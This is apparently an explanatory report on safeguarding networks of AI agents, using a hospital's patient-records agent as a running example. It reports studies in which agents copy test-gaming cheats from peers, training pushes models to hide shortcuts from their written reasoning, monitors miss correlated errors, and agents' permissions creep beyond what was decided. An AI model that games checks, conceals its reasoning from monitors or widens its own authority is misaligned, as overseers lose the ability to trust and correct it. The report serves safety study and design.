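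OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Requests between agents often fall into this category. The scheduling agent's message may not mention consent, and a model with good judgment would ask about it even if nobody had written a rule requiring it. GRACE would need a rule that applies, or a correction from its advisor afterwards.

However, faithfulness to human intent does not specify whose intent counts. The hospital's staff want the study visit to go smoothly, while the patient takes no part in the agents' conversation. Harm minimization and human agency favour asking the patient. Although the Spec is public, nobody can tell from the model's weights how the model will balance these values, so the hospital would have to test the model on many requests.

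| | Trained-in values | Added module |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change them | Mainly the model's developer, through training | The agent's owner, by editing rules |
| Unforeseen cases | The model may judge well, but unpredictably | GRACE needs a new rule, while the Superego interprets its text |
| Inspection | The stated aims are readable, the weights are not | The rules are readable |
| Removal | Requires retraining or a different model | Requires only a change to the software |

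The AgentHarm results favour using both training and a conscience module. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 72% of the harmful tasks through its training alone, and adding the tuned module raised that to 96.6%. The agent still has to check the consent registry to learn whether a particular patient has signed a form, because neither training nor a module can supply that fact.

### Shared mistakes and missing facts

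A conscience module helps most when it errs on different cases from the agent it checks. Suppose the records agent wrongly plans to send a file in 5% of the cases where consent is missing, and the module would wrongly approve sending it in 5% of those cases. If their errors are unrelated, one in 400 of the files that lack consent leaves the hospital (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%). If the module misreads the same messages as the agent, one in 20 does, the same rate as with no module.

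An agent and a module that run on the same model are probably closer to the second figure, because Li and Hai found that the errors of copies of one model are closely correlated. Using another company's model for the module would help only somewhat.

GRACE's explicit rules avoid this problem once the module has the facts. But in practice, a language model will often have to read a patient's message and decide whether it expresses a wish or foreshadows harm. If a patient writes "Sure, why not tell the whole world", both the agent and the model reading for the module might mistake the sarcasm for permission.

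A module can also misjudge a plan when it lacks information about what the agent can do. One AgentHarm task told the agent to search a doctor's email for people asking for illegitimate prescriptions and to "confirm all paid ones via email". The Superego misclassified this as fraud prevention and allowed it. Watson and colleagues think it may have lacked the information that the agent could send email, and so failed to detect that the agent would be confirming the illegal sales. The hospital should therefore give the module a list of the agent's tools, along with the actual recipient and attachment of each message, because a plan to "prepare the study visit" reveals very little about what the agent will do.

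Another weakness is that the owner, or anyone else who can edit the ethical floor, can change what it forbids, even if the floor is fixed for users. Watson and colleagues added an odd instruction to one constitution, telling the Superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees. The Superego complied at first but refused after repeated attempts, a change they describe as "intuitive suspicion". When they edited the ethical floor to permit such overrides, the Superego complied again.

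### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The Superego can read the agent's written reasoning as well as its plans, which seems useful for detecting bad intentions. Jahn and colleagues' guard could in principle use this reasoning too. However, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its answer.

Training can widen the gap between an agent's written reasoning and its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) mistakenly affected the written reasoning. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%, so counting only the words would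 have suggested that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence is one accident in one small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

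Some models can also adjust their reasoning when asked. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control the content of their written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

A conscience module could create the same pressure as Google's penalty. If the hospital retrains its records agent whenever the module objects to the agent's reasoning, the agent might learn to check for consent, or it might learn to stop mentioning that consent is missing. The hospital could reduce this risk by keeping the module's verdicts on the reasoning out of training and using them only to block messages and alert staff.

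Written reasoning still provides some evidence. If the records agent writes "no consent on file, sending anyway", the module should block the message. If the reasoning does not mention consent, it provides almost no evidence, and the module should query the registry.

Researchers are also trying to examine a model's internal activity as well as its text. Some of the tools from Anthropic's interpretability team translate this activity into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's production monitors now use these tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also require access to the model's internals, which the hospital would not have for the institute's agent and may not have for its own if it rents the model.

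### Proving to another agent that a module is running

Before sending a result that the patient has agreed to share, the hospital might want to know that a module in the research agent will stop the agent from passing it on. The institute could say so on the agent card, but the statement could be false even if the card is signed.

Watson and colleagues use the Model Context Protocol to deliver a user's constitutions to an agent, which they compare to presenting "alignment credentials". The hospital could send its consent rule to the research agent this way, but it would receive no proof that anything on the receiving side enforces the rule.

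It could also test the agent by asking it to forward an invented record without consent. A refusal would be mildly reassuring, but it might come from the model's training, or the agent might recognize the test. An outside auditor could inspect the module and issue a credential showing what was installed on the day of the inspection. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a continuous version, in which a robot must authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails. They doubt this would deter determined designers or hackers.

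Protected hardware offers stronger evidence through attestation. For the hospital, the attestation would have to include both the module's code and its rules, because the ethical floor is only text. Like FORGE, the module would also have to cover every route out of the agent.

One way to secure a route is to give the module a signing key that the rest of the agent cannot use. The module would sign each message it approves, and recipients would reject unsigned ones. The records agent could use this signature to show the institute that its module had approved a particular transfer. The signature gives the hospital less protection against onward disclosure, because if the research agent forwards the result to another laboratory, that laboratory might accept it unsigned.

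## When agents that each pass their own check still do harm together

Suppose the institute runs two research agents for the same study, each with its own conscience module. Each agent may request up to 8 patient records, and the study may receive 10 in all. Each agent requests 6. Both modules approve because 6 is less than 8, and the study receives 12 records, two over its limit. Each module applied its own agent's limit correctly, but neither had access to the other agent's request.

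The summarizing agent that leaked a test result also did harm through messages that each passed a check. Tracing the data would have stopped that leak, but it doesn't help here, because the agents may request each record and only the total is wrong.

### Scoring each agent, each pair and the whole network

*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for networks where acceptable decisions by individual agents add up to an unacceptable result. Like a conscience module, the filter sits between an agent and its actions, but it measures how far an action departs from the norms and adjusts the action instead of only approving or blocking it.

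Each norm has a function φ that is zero or positive when an action complies and negative when it doesn't. For the limit of 8 records, φ = 8 − u, where u is the number requested. The deviation score Ψ adds up the violations, giving each norm a weight α for its importance:

Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ)

With a weight of 1, a request for 6 records scores 0 and a request for 11 scores 3. For a network, the total score has three parts:

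Ψ_total = Σ Ψ_individual + Σ Ψ_pair + Ψ_global

- **Individual terms** cover norms for one agent, such as the limit of 8 records.
- **Pairwise terms** cover norms between two agents, such as the distance two robots must keep.
- **The global term** covers the network as a whole, such as the study's limit of 10.

In the example, both individual terms are 0 and the global term is 12 − 10 = 2. Batzorig and colleagues prove that the total is zero only if the norms at all three levels hold. A network can therefore have a positive score even when every agent complies with its own norms.

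### A correction that stops too early

The filter looks for actions that are close to the proposed ones but have a lower score. It minimizes the squared change plus the score multiplied by η, which sets the strength of the correction. For the two requests, this means minimizing

(u₁ − 6)² + (u₂ − 6)² + η · max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 10)

As long as the total is above 10, the best value for each request is 6 − η/2. If both agents had asked for 8 records, the best value would be 8 − η/2.

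| η | Each request, if both asked for 6 | Total | Each request, if both asked for 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

With η = 1, the filter reduces each request from 6 to 5.5 and leaves the study one record over its limit. The objective it minimizes is then 1.5 (0.5 for the changes plus 1 for the remaining violation), compared with 2 if it cut both requests to 5. With a weak penalty, the filter therefore changes an action too little to restore compliance, although Batzorig and colleagues describe it as changing an action only as much as necessary to do so.

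A value of η that works for smaller requests can also fail for larger ones. With η = 2, the limit holds if both agents ask for 6 but not if both ask for 8, and an agent that exaggerates its needs gets more records. A soft penalty like this is reasonable when a small violation does little harm. For patient records, the hospital should refuse any request that would take the total past 10.

A stronger penalty doesn't help if each filter checks only its own agent. Each individual term is already zero, so both requests stay at 6 however large η is. Some component has to check the two requests together. The hospital's gateway could keep a running count, but it would have to reserve records as it approves them, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both pass against a count of zero. If the agents asked two different hospitals, each hospital would count only 6, so the institute or the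 consent registry would have to keep the count. Batzorig and colleagues leave open how agents should share responsibility for the pairwise and global terms. They also assume that somebody has specified the norms in advance, so if nobody thought to limit the study's total, no term covers it.

### Accumulated "guilt"

The filter also keeps a running total of violations, which Batzorig and colleagues call mechanical guilt:

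G = Σ γᵗ · Dₜ

Dₜ is the deviation score at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the study exceeds its limit by two records on each of the first three days and γ is 0.9, the guilt is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42.

People overseeing the network can read this number at any time, but the discount makes it poor at warning them of new violations. The same violation 30 days later would add less than 0.09, so the total would barely change if an agent behaved well for a month and then started breaking rules. Setting γ to 1 avoids this. Batzorig and colleagues also want expected guilt to approach zero over a long period. The total never falls, so this would require a network that never breaks a norm. A falling daily average would be a more realistic aim.

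### Four simulated agents

Batzorig and colleagues illustrate the filter with a simulation in which four agents cross a shared space to reach random goals. A pairwise norm requires any two agents to keep a minimum distance from each other. The table gives averages over 200 runs, with guilt measured relative to the agents that had no filter.

| Filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Guilt |
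|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Individual terms only | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| With pairwise terms | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| With pairwise and global terms | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

Individual terms made almost no difference, and the drop of 0.8 points may be chance. Adding the pairwise terms prevented most near-collisions but reduced completed tasks by about four points. This result matches the mathematical prediction and is easy to achieve in simulation, where software can measure the distance between two points exactly. Batzorig and colleagues have not yet compared the filter with existing safety methods or tried it on physical robots.

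A test with a language model suggests the same, although it involved a single agent whose own actions added up. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) limited the total amount of information a calendar agent was allowed to disclose. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose, there were still 20 violations. A guard that tracked the total prevented every violation and blocked no harmless runs. An agent running on another model never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

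### Violations that no single run reveals

A running total isn't always enough. Suppose the scheduling agent may offer the institute any free appointment but may not reveal test results. If it offers Tuesdays for patients with a certain mutation and Wednesdays for everyone else, the institute can infer the result from the day. Each offer is permitted, so detecting the leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the test result.

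Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. They also gave nine language models a similar case, in which the slot offered depended on whether a busy hour was a confidential interview. Eight of the nine models never blocked the violation when they judged one step at a time. When shown both runs together, eight detected it in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

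The hospital can prevent this leak more easily than detect it. If the scheduling agent never learns test results, its offers can't depend on them. This is a good reason to keep that agent out of patients' files and to stop the records agent from mentioning results to it.

Components can also each give consistent probabilities that conflict when combined. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, found that the combined probabilities broke the basic rules of probability in 33% to 94% of cases, and that having another language model merge them did not solve the problem.

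### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents in a network also read each other's work, which can change whether they follow a rule. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so correct code fails it. The instructions forbid writing code for particular test inputs and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. An honest agent submits correct code or reports the problem, while a cheating agent makes its code return the expected wrong answer.

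Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. 7% of that model's agents cheated when working alone.

Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

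Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

The hospital could create the same temptation. If its gateway accepts any outgoing message that carries a consent number, and the agents know this, a records agent could invent a number. The log would mark the message as accepted, and the next agent to read the log would see that inventing a number works and appears to be allowed.

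### Why rejection is not enough

Vaid then varied what the record showed about a cheat. The rows below come from separate experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between them mean little.

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with no statement about what is accepted | 64% |
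| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| Honest work only | 4% |

Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. Agents cheated far less with the reviewer's rejections than with an accepting label, but still about five times as often as they did alone.

Agents probably copy cheats for two reasons, and the experiments support both. An accepting label works as permission, since changing only the label changed how many agents copied the same code. A visible cheat also shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why they copied even rejected ones. Honest failures can encourage cheating too. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

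Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. The hospital should therefore check a consent number against the registry, and let agents raise objections, before its log marks a message as accepted.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, even though its record was empty. They cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Replacing an agent's conversation history after an incident may therefore remove most of the effect.

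### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The honest agents stayed silent in some networks and posted warnings about the faulty test in others.

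Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. With warnings, it was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

The spread depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though a planted cheater was active there too. Every experiment used programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures can't be applied to health records. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes apparent spread among agents outside such experiments, but the strength of that spread is unclear because those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

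The results also depend on the model. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found a different pattern with older models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The hospital would have to test each new model in a team as well as alone, since gpt-5.6-luna looked fairly safe until it was shown what its teammates had done.

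### Keeping modules and validators independent

A conscience module built on a language model could be open to the same influence if it reads everything its agent reads. It is safer to give the module the rule, the proposed message and the registry's answer, and to leave out the record of other agents' unpunished violations. *PAVE* (2026) describes how one unpunished violation can change what nearby agents expect of each other, and proposes a different design in which a separate module decides whether the agent complies. The agent still sees what its peers do, so its resistance depends on how that module decides.

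Vaid's reviewer ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the workers, and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model can evidently recognize a cheat when asked to review it and still commit one when asked to finish a task. This gives some support for having a separate component judge the agents, even if it runs on the same model.

But that reviewer judged submissions by reading their code, and the experiment doesn't show how it would judge after reading a long list of accepted cheats. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that models may conform to a group for reasons other than taking its opinions as evidence. Validators should therefore record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, as TRUST's auditors do. Past approvals could also influence them, so the hospital should occasionally plant violations and check that the validators still object.

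Auditors need the details of a blocked attempt, but an agent that reads those details in a public log may learn how to repeat it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading. Until someone runs that test, the hospital could keep the details in a log that only auditors can open and tell the agents only that a violation led to a penalty.

Evidence from another setting suggests that such notices can help. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested purchasing agents under a rule that favoured certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. When audits were unlikely and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials, but in 92% after reading that a peer had been fined. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect,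 significantly lowering compliance in only two of the twelve models.

### When compliance spreads instead

A good example can also influence other agents. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) set up 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth following a script. The tasks again contained a test that agents could pass only by cheating. The scripted agent said that it had cheated, said that it had left the test failing and reported it, or said nothing. The table shows how often the other agents cheated.

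| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The honest peer lowered cheating by about seven points overall, and DeepSeek agents account for two thirds of that drop. Timing explains part of the difference between models. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written the expected answer into their code before the peer posted anything, and none of them read its message. DeepSeek agents usually tried an honest solution first, so the message reached them while they could still change their approach. In a smaller set of teams that mixed models from different companies, the honest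 peer did not lower cheating.

Agents picked up excuses for cheating as well as the behaviour itself. When a peer said that it had cheated and that everyone did, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described it as normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Some called it the team's norm, although only one scripted teammate had endorsed it. If the hospital's agents share written reasons for their decisions, a bad reason could outlast the decision it came from.

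Larger groups of cooperative agents may have a stronger influence. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and can put some into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each agent earns more by keeping its own tokens. Qwen Plus never contributed when it played with copies of itself without communication. When it played in a group with four Claude agents and no enforcer, cooperation stayed at 99.5%.

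The Claude agents' example probably explains only part of that change, because the mixed group could also communicate. When copies of Qwen could communicate, they contributed in 62% of cases. The influence was also limited, since Qwen and Grok, the two models that contributed least on their own, both drifted towards contributing nothing by the final round when they were in the same group. Cooperation in mixed groups returned to 99% or more when an elected manager could punish and reward agents. Each setup had only five trials, and any contribution above zero counted as cooperation.

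Agents can also develop their own norms. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource, learn from successful peers, punish overuse and vote on a common rule. Some groups developed cooperative norms, with consistent differences between models. But *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that when researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, the norms that emerge largely follow from those payoffs. Agents that overharvest eventually run out of the resource themselves, whereas agents that send records without consent lose nothing, because the harm falls on patients outside the network. The hospital therefore can't expect a norm of asking for consent to emerge in the same way.

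## Combining the safeguards and deciding who may change the rules

A hospital that uses several of these safeguards has to decide which one prevails when they disagree, and who may change them. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) works through one such decision second by second, using the example of cooling an office building.

### An energy request from proposal to log

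At 13:20 on a summer afternoon, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00. The building operator's agent controls the cooling, a tenant agent represents the occupants, and a carbon agent tracks emissions. A verifier, which is separate from all four agents, checks every command before it reaches the equipment. It applies two tiers of rules:

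- **Ordinary rules** can change by agreement. Temperatures should stay between 21 and 26 degrees Celsius, but the tenant agent may raise the upper limit by up to one degree for a paid event.
- **Entrenched rules** hold whatever the agents agree. No occupied area may exceed 28 degrees, and there are limits on the cooling equipment, peak power and carbon. Changing one requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and a person's signature.

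The verifier predicts temperatures with a simplified model of the building. The model's stated margin of error is 1.2 degrees either way at 95% confidence. The verifier compares the prediction directly with the ordinary limit, but adds the margin before comparing it with the entrenched limit. A plan therefore fails if its predicted temperature exceeds 26.8 degrees, even though the tenant agent has agreed to 27.

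| | First proposal | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water | 3 degrees warmer | 2 degrees warmer, after extra cooling from 13:30 |
| Cut in demand | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Highest predicted temperature | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| Prediction plus margin | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Ordinary limit of 27 | Fails | Passes |
| Entrenched limit of 28 | Fails | Passes |
| Verdict | Refused at 13:20:19 | Accepted at 13:20:47 |

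The operator's agent first proposed a larger cut than the grid needed, because the payment rises with the size of the cut. The refusal listed the broken rules, the margin and the hours affected, which gave the agent enough information to revise its plan within the contract's 60-second limit. If no plan had passed, the building would have stayed on its standing schedule, which the verifier keeps certified.

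None of the four agents refuses anything in this example. A conscience module in the operator's agent might have rejected the first plan earlier, but the occupants' protection doesn't depend on one.

An operator who thinks a refusal was wrong can appeal to human auditors. The auditors have less evidence for judging refusals, because thermometers record the result of a wrongly permitted command but nothing records what a refused command would have done. Ghoroghi suggests rerunning the refused plan on a more detailed model with the actual weather. An append-only log keeps the request, both signed proposals, the tenant agent's consent, the model version, the refusal and the measured outcome. Carbon is checked afterwards against meter readings, since one event matters little and forecasts of the grid's emissions are uncertain.

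The event is an illustration and has not been run in a real building. Ghoroghi acknowledges that real margins are commonly larger than 1.2 degrees, which would change the outcome. With a margin of 1.4 degrees, the revised plan would reach 28.1 degrees and fail. With a margin of 2, no plan predicted to exceed 26 degrees could pass, so the tenant agent's power to relax the limit would be useless. The paper is a research agenda with twelve open questions, including which rules should block a command and which should only trigger an audit.

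Ghoroghi would entrench a rule if the worst harm from letting the parties present change it exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The hospital's consent rule meets this test because the patient takes no part in the agents' conversation and a disclosure cannot be undone. The institute's daily request limit could be an ordinary rule. The hospital can also copy the safety margin by treating an unclear answer from the consent registry as a refusal.

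### What each extra check adds

Both temperature limits rely on the same model, so a sensor that reads two degrees too low could defeat both. The hospital has the same problem if its policy engine and conscience module both rely on a file's label.

Two checks that each miss 10% of forbidden transfers together miss 1% if they fail independently (0.10 × 0.10), but still 10% if every miss comes from a wrong label that both use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the multiplied miss rate as a figure to correct wherever the checks don't fail independently.

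Most cases lie in between. Suppose a wrong label on 5% of the forbidden files defeats every check, and each check independently misses another 5.3% of the rest. Each still misses about 10% alone, but two together miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

Wrongful refusals become more common as checks are added, because any one check can stop a legitimate request. If each check independently refuses 5% of legitimate requests, n checks together refuse 1 − 0.95ⁿ of them.

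| Checks | Missed, if independent | Missed, with the shared wrong labels | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 18.5% |

With shared wrong labels, the third and fourth checks prevent almost no further leaks but nearly double the wrongful refusals.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of checks on agent actions with known correct verdicts. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. A set of fixed rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. The tests did not include attackers who adapted to the checks, and Yang warns that someone who knows the fixed rules can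 write an action that none of them matches.

Checks built by different people are not necessarily independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. The hospital would gain more from a check that uses different evidence. A program that searches attachments for the names of genes and mutations might catch a mislabelled test result that another check of the label could not.

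### Limits that loosen without a decision

With four checks, staff would have to review nearly one in five legitimate requests. If they approve almost all the requests they review, they will be tempted to turn a check off.

Joshi and colleagues call the likely result authority creep. They describe financial firms that introduce an agent to support human decisions, then gradually drop confirmation steps and raise the limits on what it may do alone. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but the oversight of a cautious pilot project, although nobody decided that it should. In the hospital, staff might at first confirm every outside transfer, then only the first transfer to each institute, then none. Each step could look reasonable after a few months without mistakes.

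Joshi and colleagues propose putting the limit in the policy, so that raising it requires a recorded change by someone with the authority to make it, instead of a quiet edit to a settings file. The change may still be unwise, but someone has to take responsibility for it.

An agent's authority can also grow while every written limit stays the same. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes permissions that a user granted for one purpose gradually extending to others. In one case, an agent took over an engineer's place in an approval process, and a control meant to require a second person accepted the engineer's approval even though the engineer was no longer making the decision. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them as circumstances change, let them expire, or audit whether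 they were still current when an agent used them. The hospital could give every permission an end date, so that it expires unless someone decides to renew it.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority. The agent's authority can rise and fall below that ceiling, but its own performance can never raise the ceiling. After a year without errors, the records agent might be allowed to send results without a staff member's confirmation when consent has been given, but it still could not send a result without consent.

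### Who may change a rule

A hospital's board cannot write every rule for every department, so Joshi and colleagues want a protocol that lets a lower authority extend a higher authority's rules but not override them. They list this as an open problem, and part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as overriding. Suppose the board has banned sending records without consent, and the genetics department proposes four changes.

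| Proposed change | Effect | Should the board have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Require a genetic counsellor's signature as well as consent | Fewer transfers | No |
| Allow appointment summaries to go to research partners | Permits what the default forbade | Yes |
| Reclassify test results without names as research data | Removes files from the ban | Yes |
| Stop notifying patients about repeat transfers | Removes a duty | Yes |

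Only the first change clearly tightens the rules. The third is the easiest to miss, because the department would edit the ontology and leave the text of the board's ban untouched. A protocol that only compared the wording of rules would let it through. A safer protocol would compare what agents may and must do before and after the change, and require the board's approval if the change would allow them anything new or release them from any duty. This comparison would cover only the cases that somebody has described to the software, so the board would still need to review changes to the ontology.

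### Separate bodies to write, apply and judge the rules

If the records agent could edit the consent rule, send the file and then audit the transfer, it could approve its own mistake at every stage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) argues that many agent systems have this flaw, and proposes dividing the work as constitutions divide government. Agents negotiate the rules for a task and write them into a smart contract. Ordinary software carries out the task within those rules, and an adjudication branch under human control checks the results and penalizes the owners of agents that break the rules. Ruan works for the foundation behind the digital token the design uses, so he has an interest in its adoption.

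*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) lets agents write some rules, which seems risky, but restricts them to setting budgets, deadlines and quality standards. People set the rules for judging the agents, such as the minimum stake and the threshold for freezing an agent. Under the same division, the hospital's agents could agree on when to deliver a result, but people would decide what counts as consent.

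Each added body takes time and money. AgentCity has six stages for making a rule and seven for carrying out a task. Ruan's full design has more than sixty governing institutions, and its smallest version, for a single organization, has eight. Cooperation between organizations, such as the hospital and the institute, would need another twelve. Ruan aims to keep the cost of governance to at most 5% of the value of transactions within one organization, 8% between cooperating organizations and 12% at the largest scale, but he has not yet tested whether this is achievable.

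The bodies can also be captured and come to serve those they are supposed to oversee. Ruan acknowledges that his design has no formal way to detect capture, and that he has not proved that the chain of auditors auditing auditors ends. Ruan and Zhang try to protect adjudicators with a minimum panel of five, rotation, and a ban on judging cases involving their own agents. They also calculate that bribing enough adjudicators would cost 67% to 80% of the value at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. On those figures, however, a briber who could obtain the full value would still profit. Their paper sets out an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to test the whole design, but lists the main language model as still to be chosen.

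The hospital can get most of the benefit with far fewer groups. Its privacy board could write the consent rule, its gateway could apply it, and an auditor who reports to neither the board nor the technical staff could review the log. Nobody who can change the rule should be able to edit the log, and the records agent should not be able to change either.

### When the hospital's and the institute's rules conflict

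Suppose the patient has signed a general consent to genetic research. The hospital requires consent that names the study, but the institute accepts general consent and requires its research agent to collect every participant's result within two days.

Software can easily choose between two conflicting rules. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) compares their priority numbers first. If those are equal, "deny" beats "approve" and "approve" beats "allow". If the rules are still tied, the more specific one wins, and after that the version number decides. This works inside one organization, where somebody has the authority to assign the priorities, but two organizations can each give their own rule the highest number. If the institute's "allow" has priority 10 and the hospital's "deny" has priority 5, the result leaves the hospital despite the hospital's rule.

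*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) lists other methods, including votes, a language model that settles the disagreement, and a fixed rule that denials always override permissions. It finds that none offers formal guarantees when the policies differ in kind, such as a soft rule about content and a hard rule about access. Letting denials override permissions would protect the patient here, but it cannot settle a conflict between two duties.

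The hospital's rule should govern whether the result leaves the hospital. The institute can oblige its own agent to ask for the result, but that does not permit the records agent to send it. The hospital's policy engine should therefore never treat the institute's rules as permissions. If the research agent cannot meet its two-day deadline, the institute has to extend the deadline or release the agent from the duty.

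The two organizations should name the people who will settle disputes before their agents exchange any data. They might choose the hospital's privacy officer and the head of the study, and have an outside ethics committee decide if those two disagree. In Ruan's procedure for deadlocks, an agent first tries to narrow the disagreement. If that fails, a human committee can settle the disputed terms or cancel the task. In this case, the patient may be able to end the dispute sooner by signing a consent form that names the study.

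While the request awaits a decision, the result stays in the hospital. If nobody decides in time, the request expires. The study visit may have to be rescheduled. Ghoroghi points out a similar imbalance in the office building, where an operator can be compensated later for a wrongful refusal, but an overheated occupant suffers immediately.

Waiting can also cause harm, though. If the patient reacts badly to a study drug, a doctor may need the genetic result within minutes. Ghoroghi leaves open what a verifier should do when every available option breaks an entrenched rule, as might happen when a heatwave, a grid limit and a broken chiller coincide. The hospital should settle its emergency procedure in advance. It could let an on-call doctor release the result to the treating doctor without sending it to the research agent.

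A conflict that arises after a transfer is harder to handle, because the hospital can no longer block the transfer. Suppose the patient withdraws from the study. The hospital's rules require the institute to erase the result, but the institute's rules require it to keep study data for ten years so that others can check its findings. Until somebody decides, the institute could keep the result locked, without using it or passing it on. This would keep both options open, whereas erasing the result or analysing it further could not be undone. The hospital has to get this arrangement into the contract before the first transfer, while it can still refuse to send anything.
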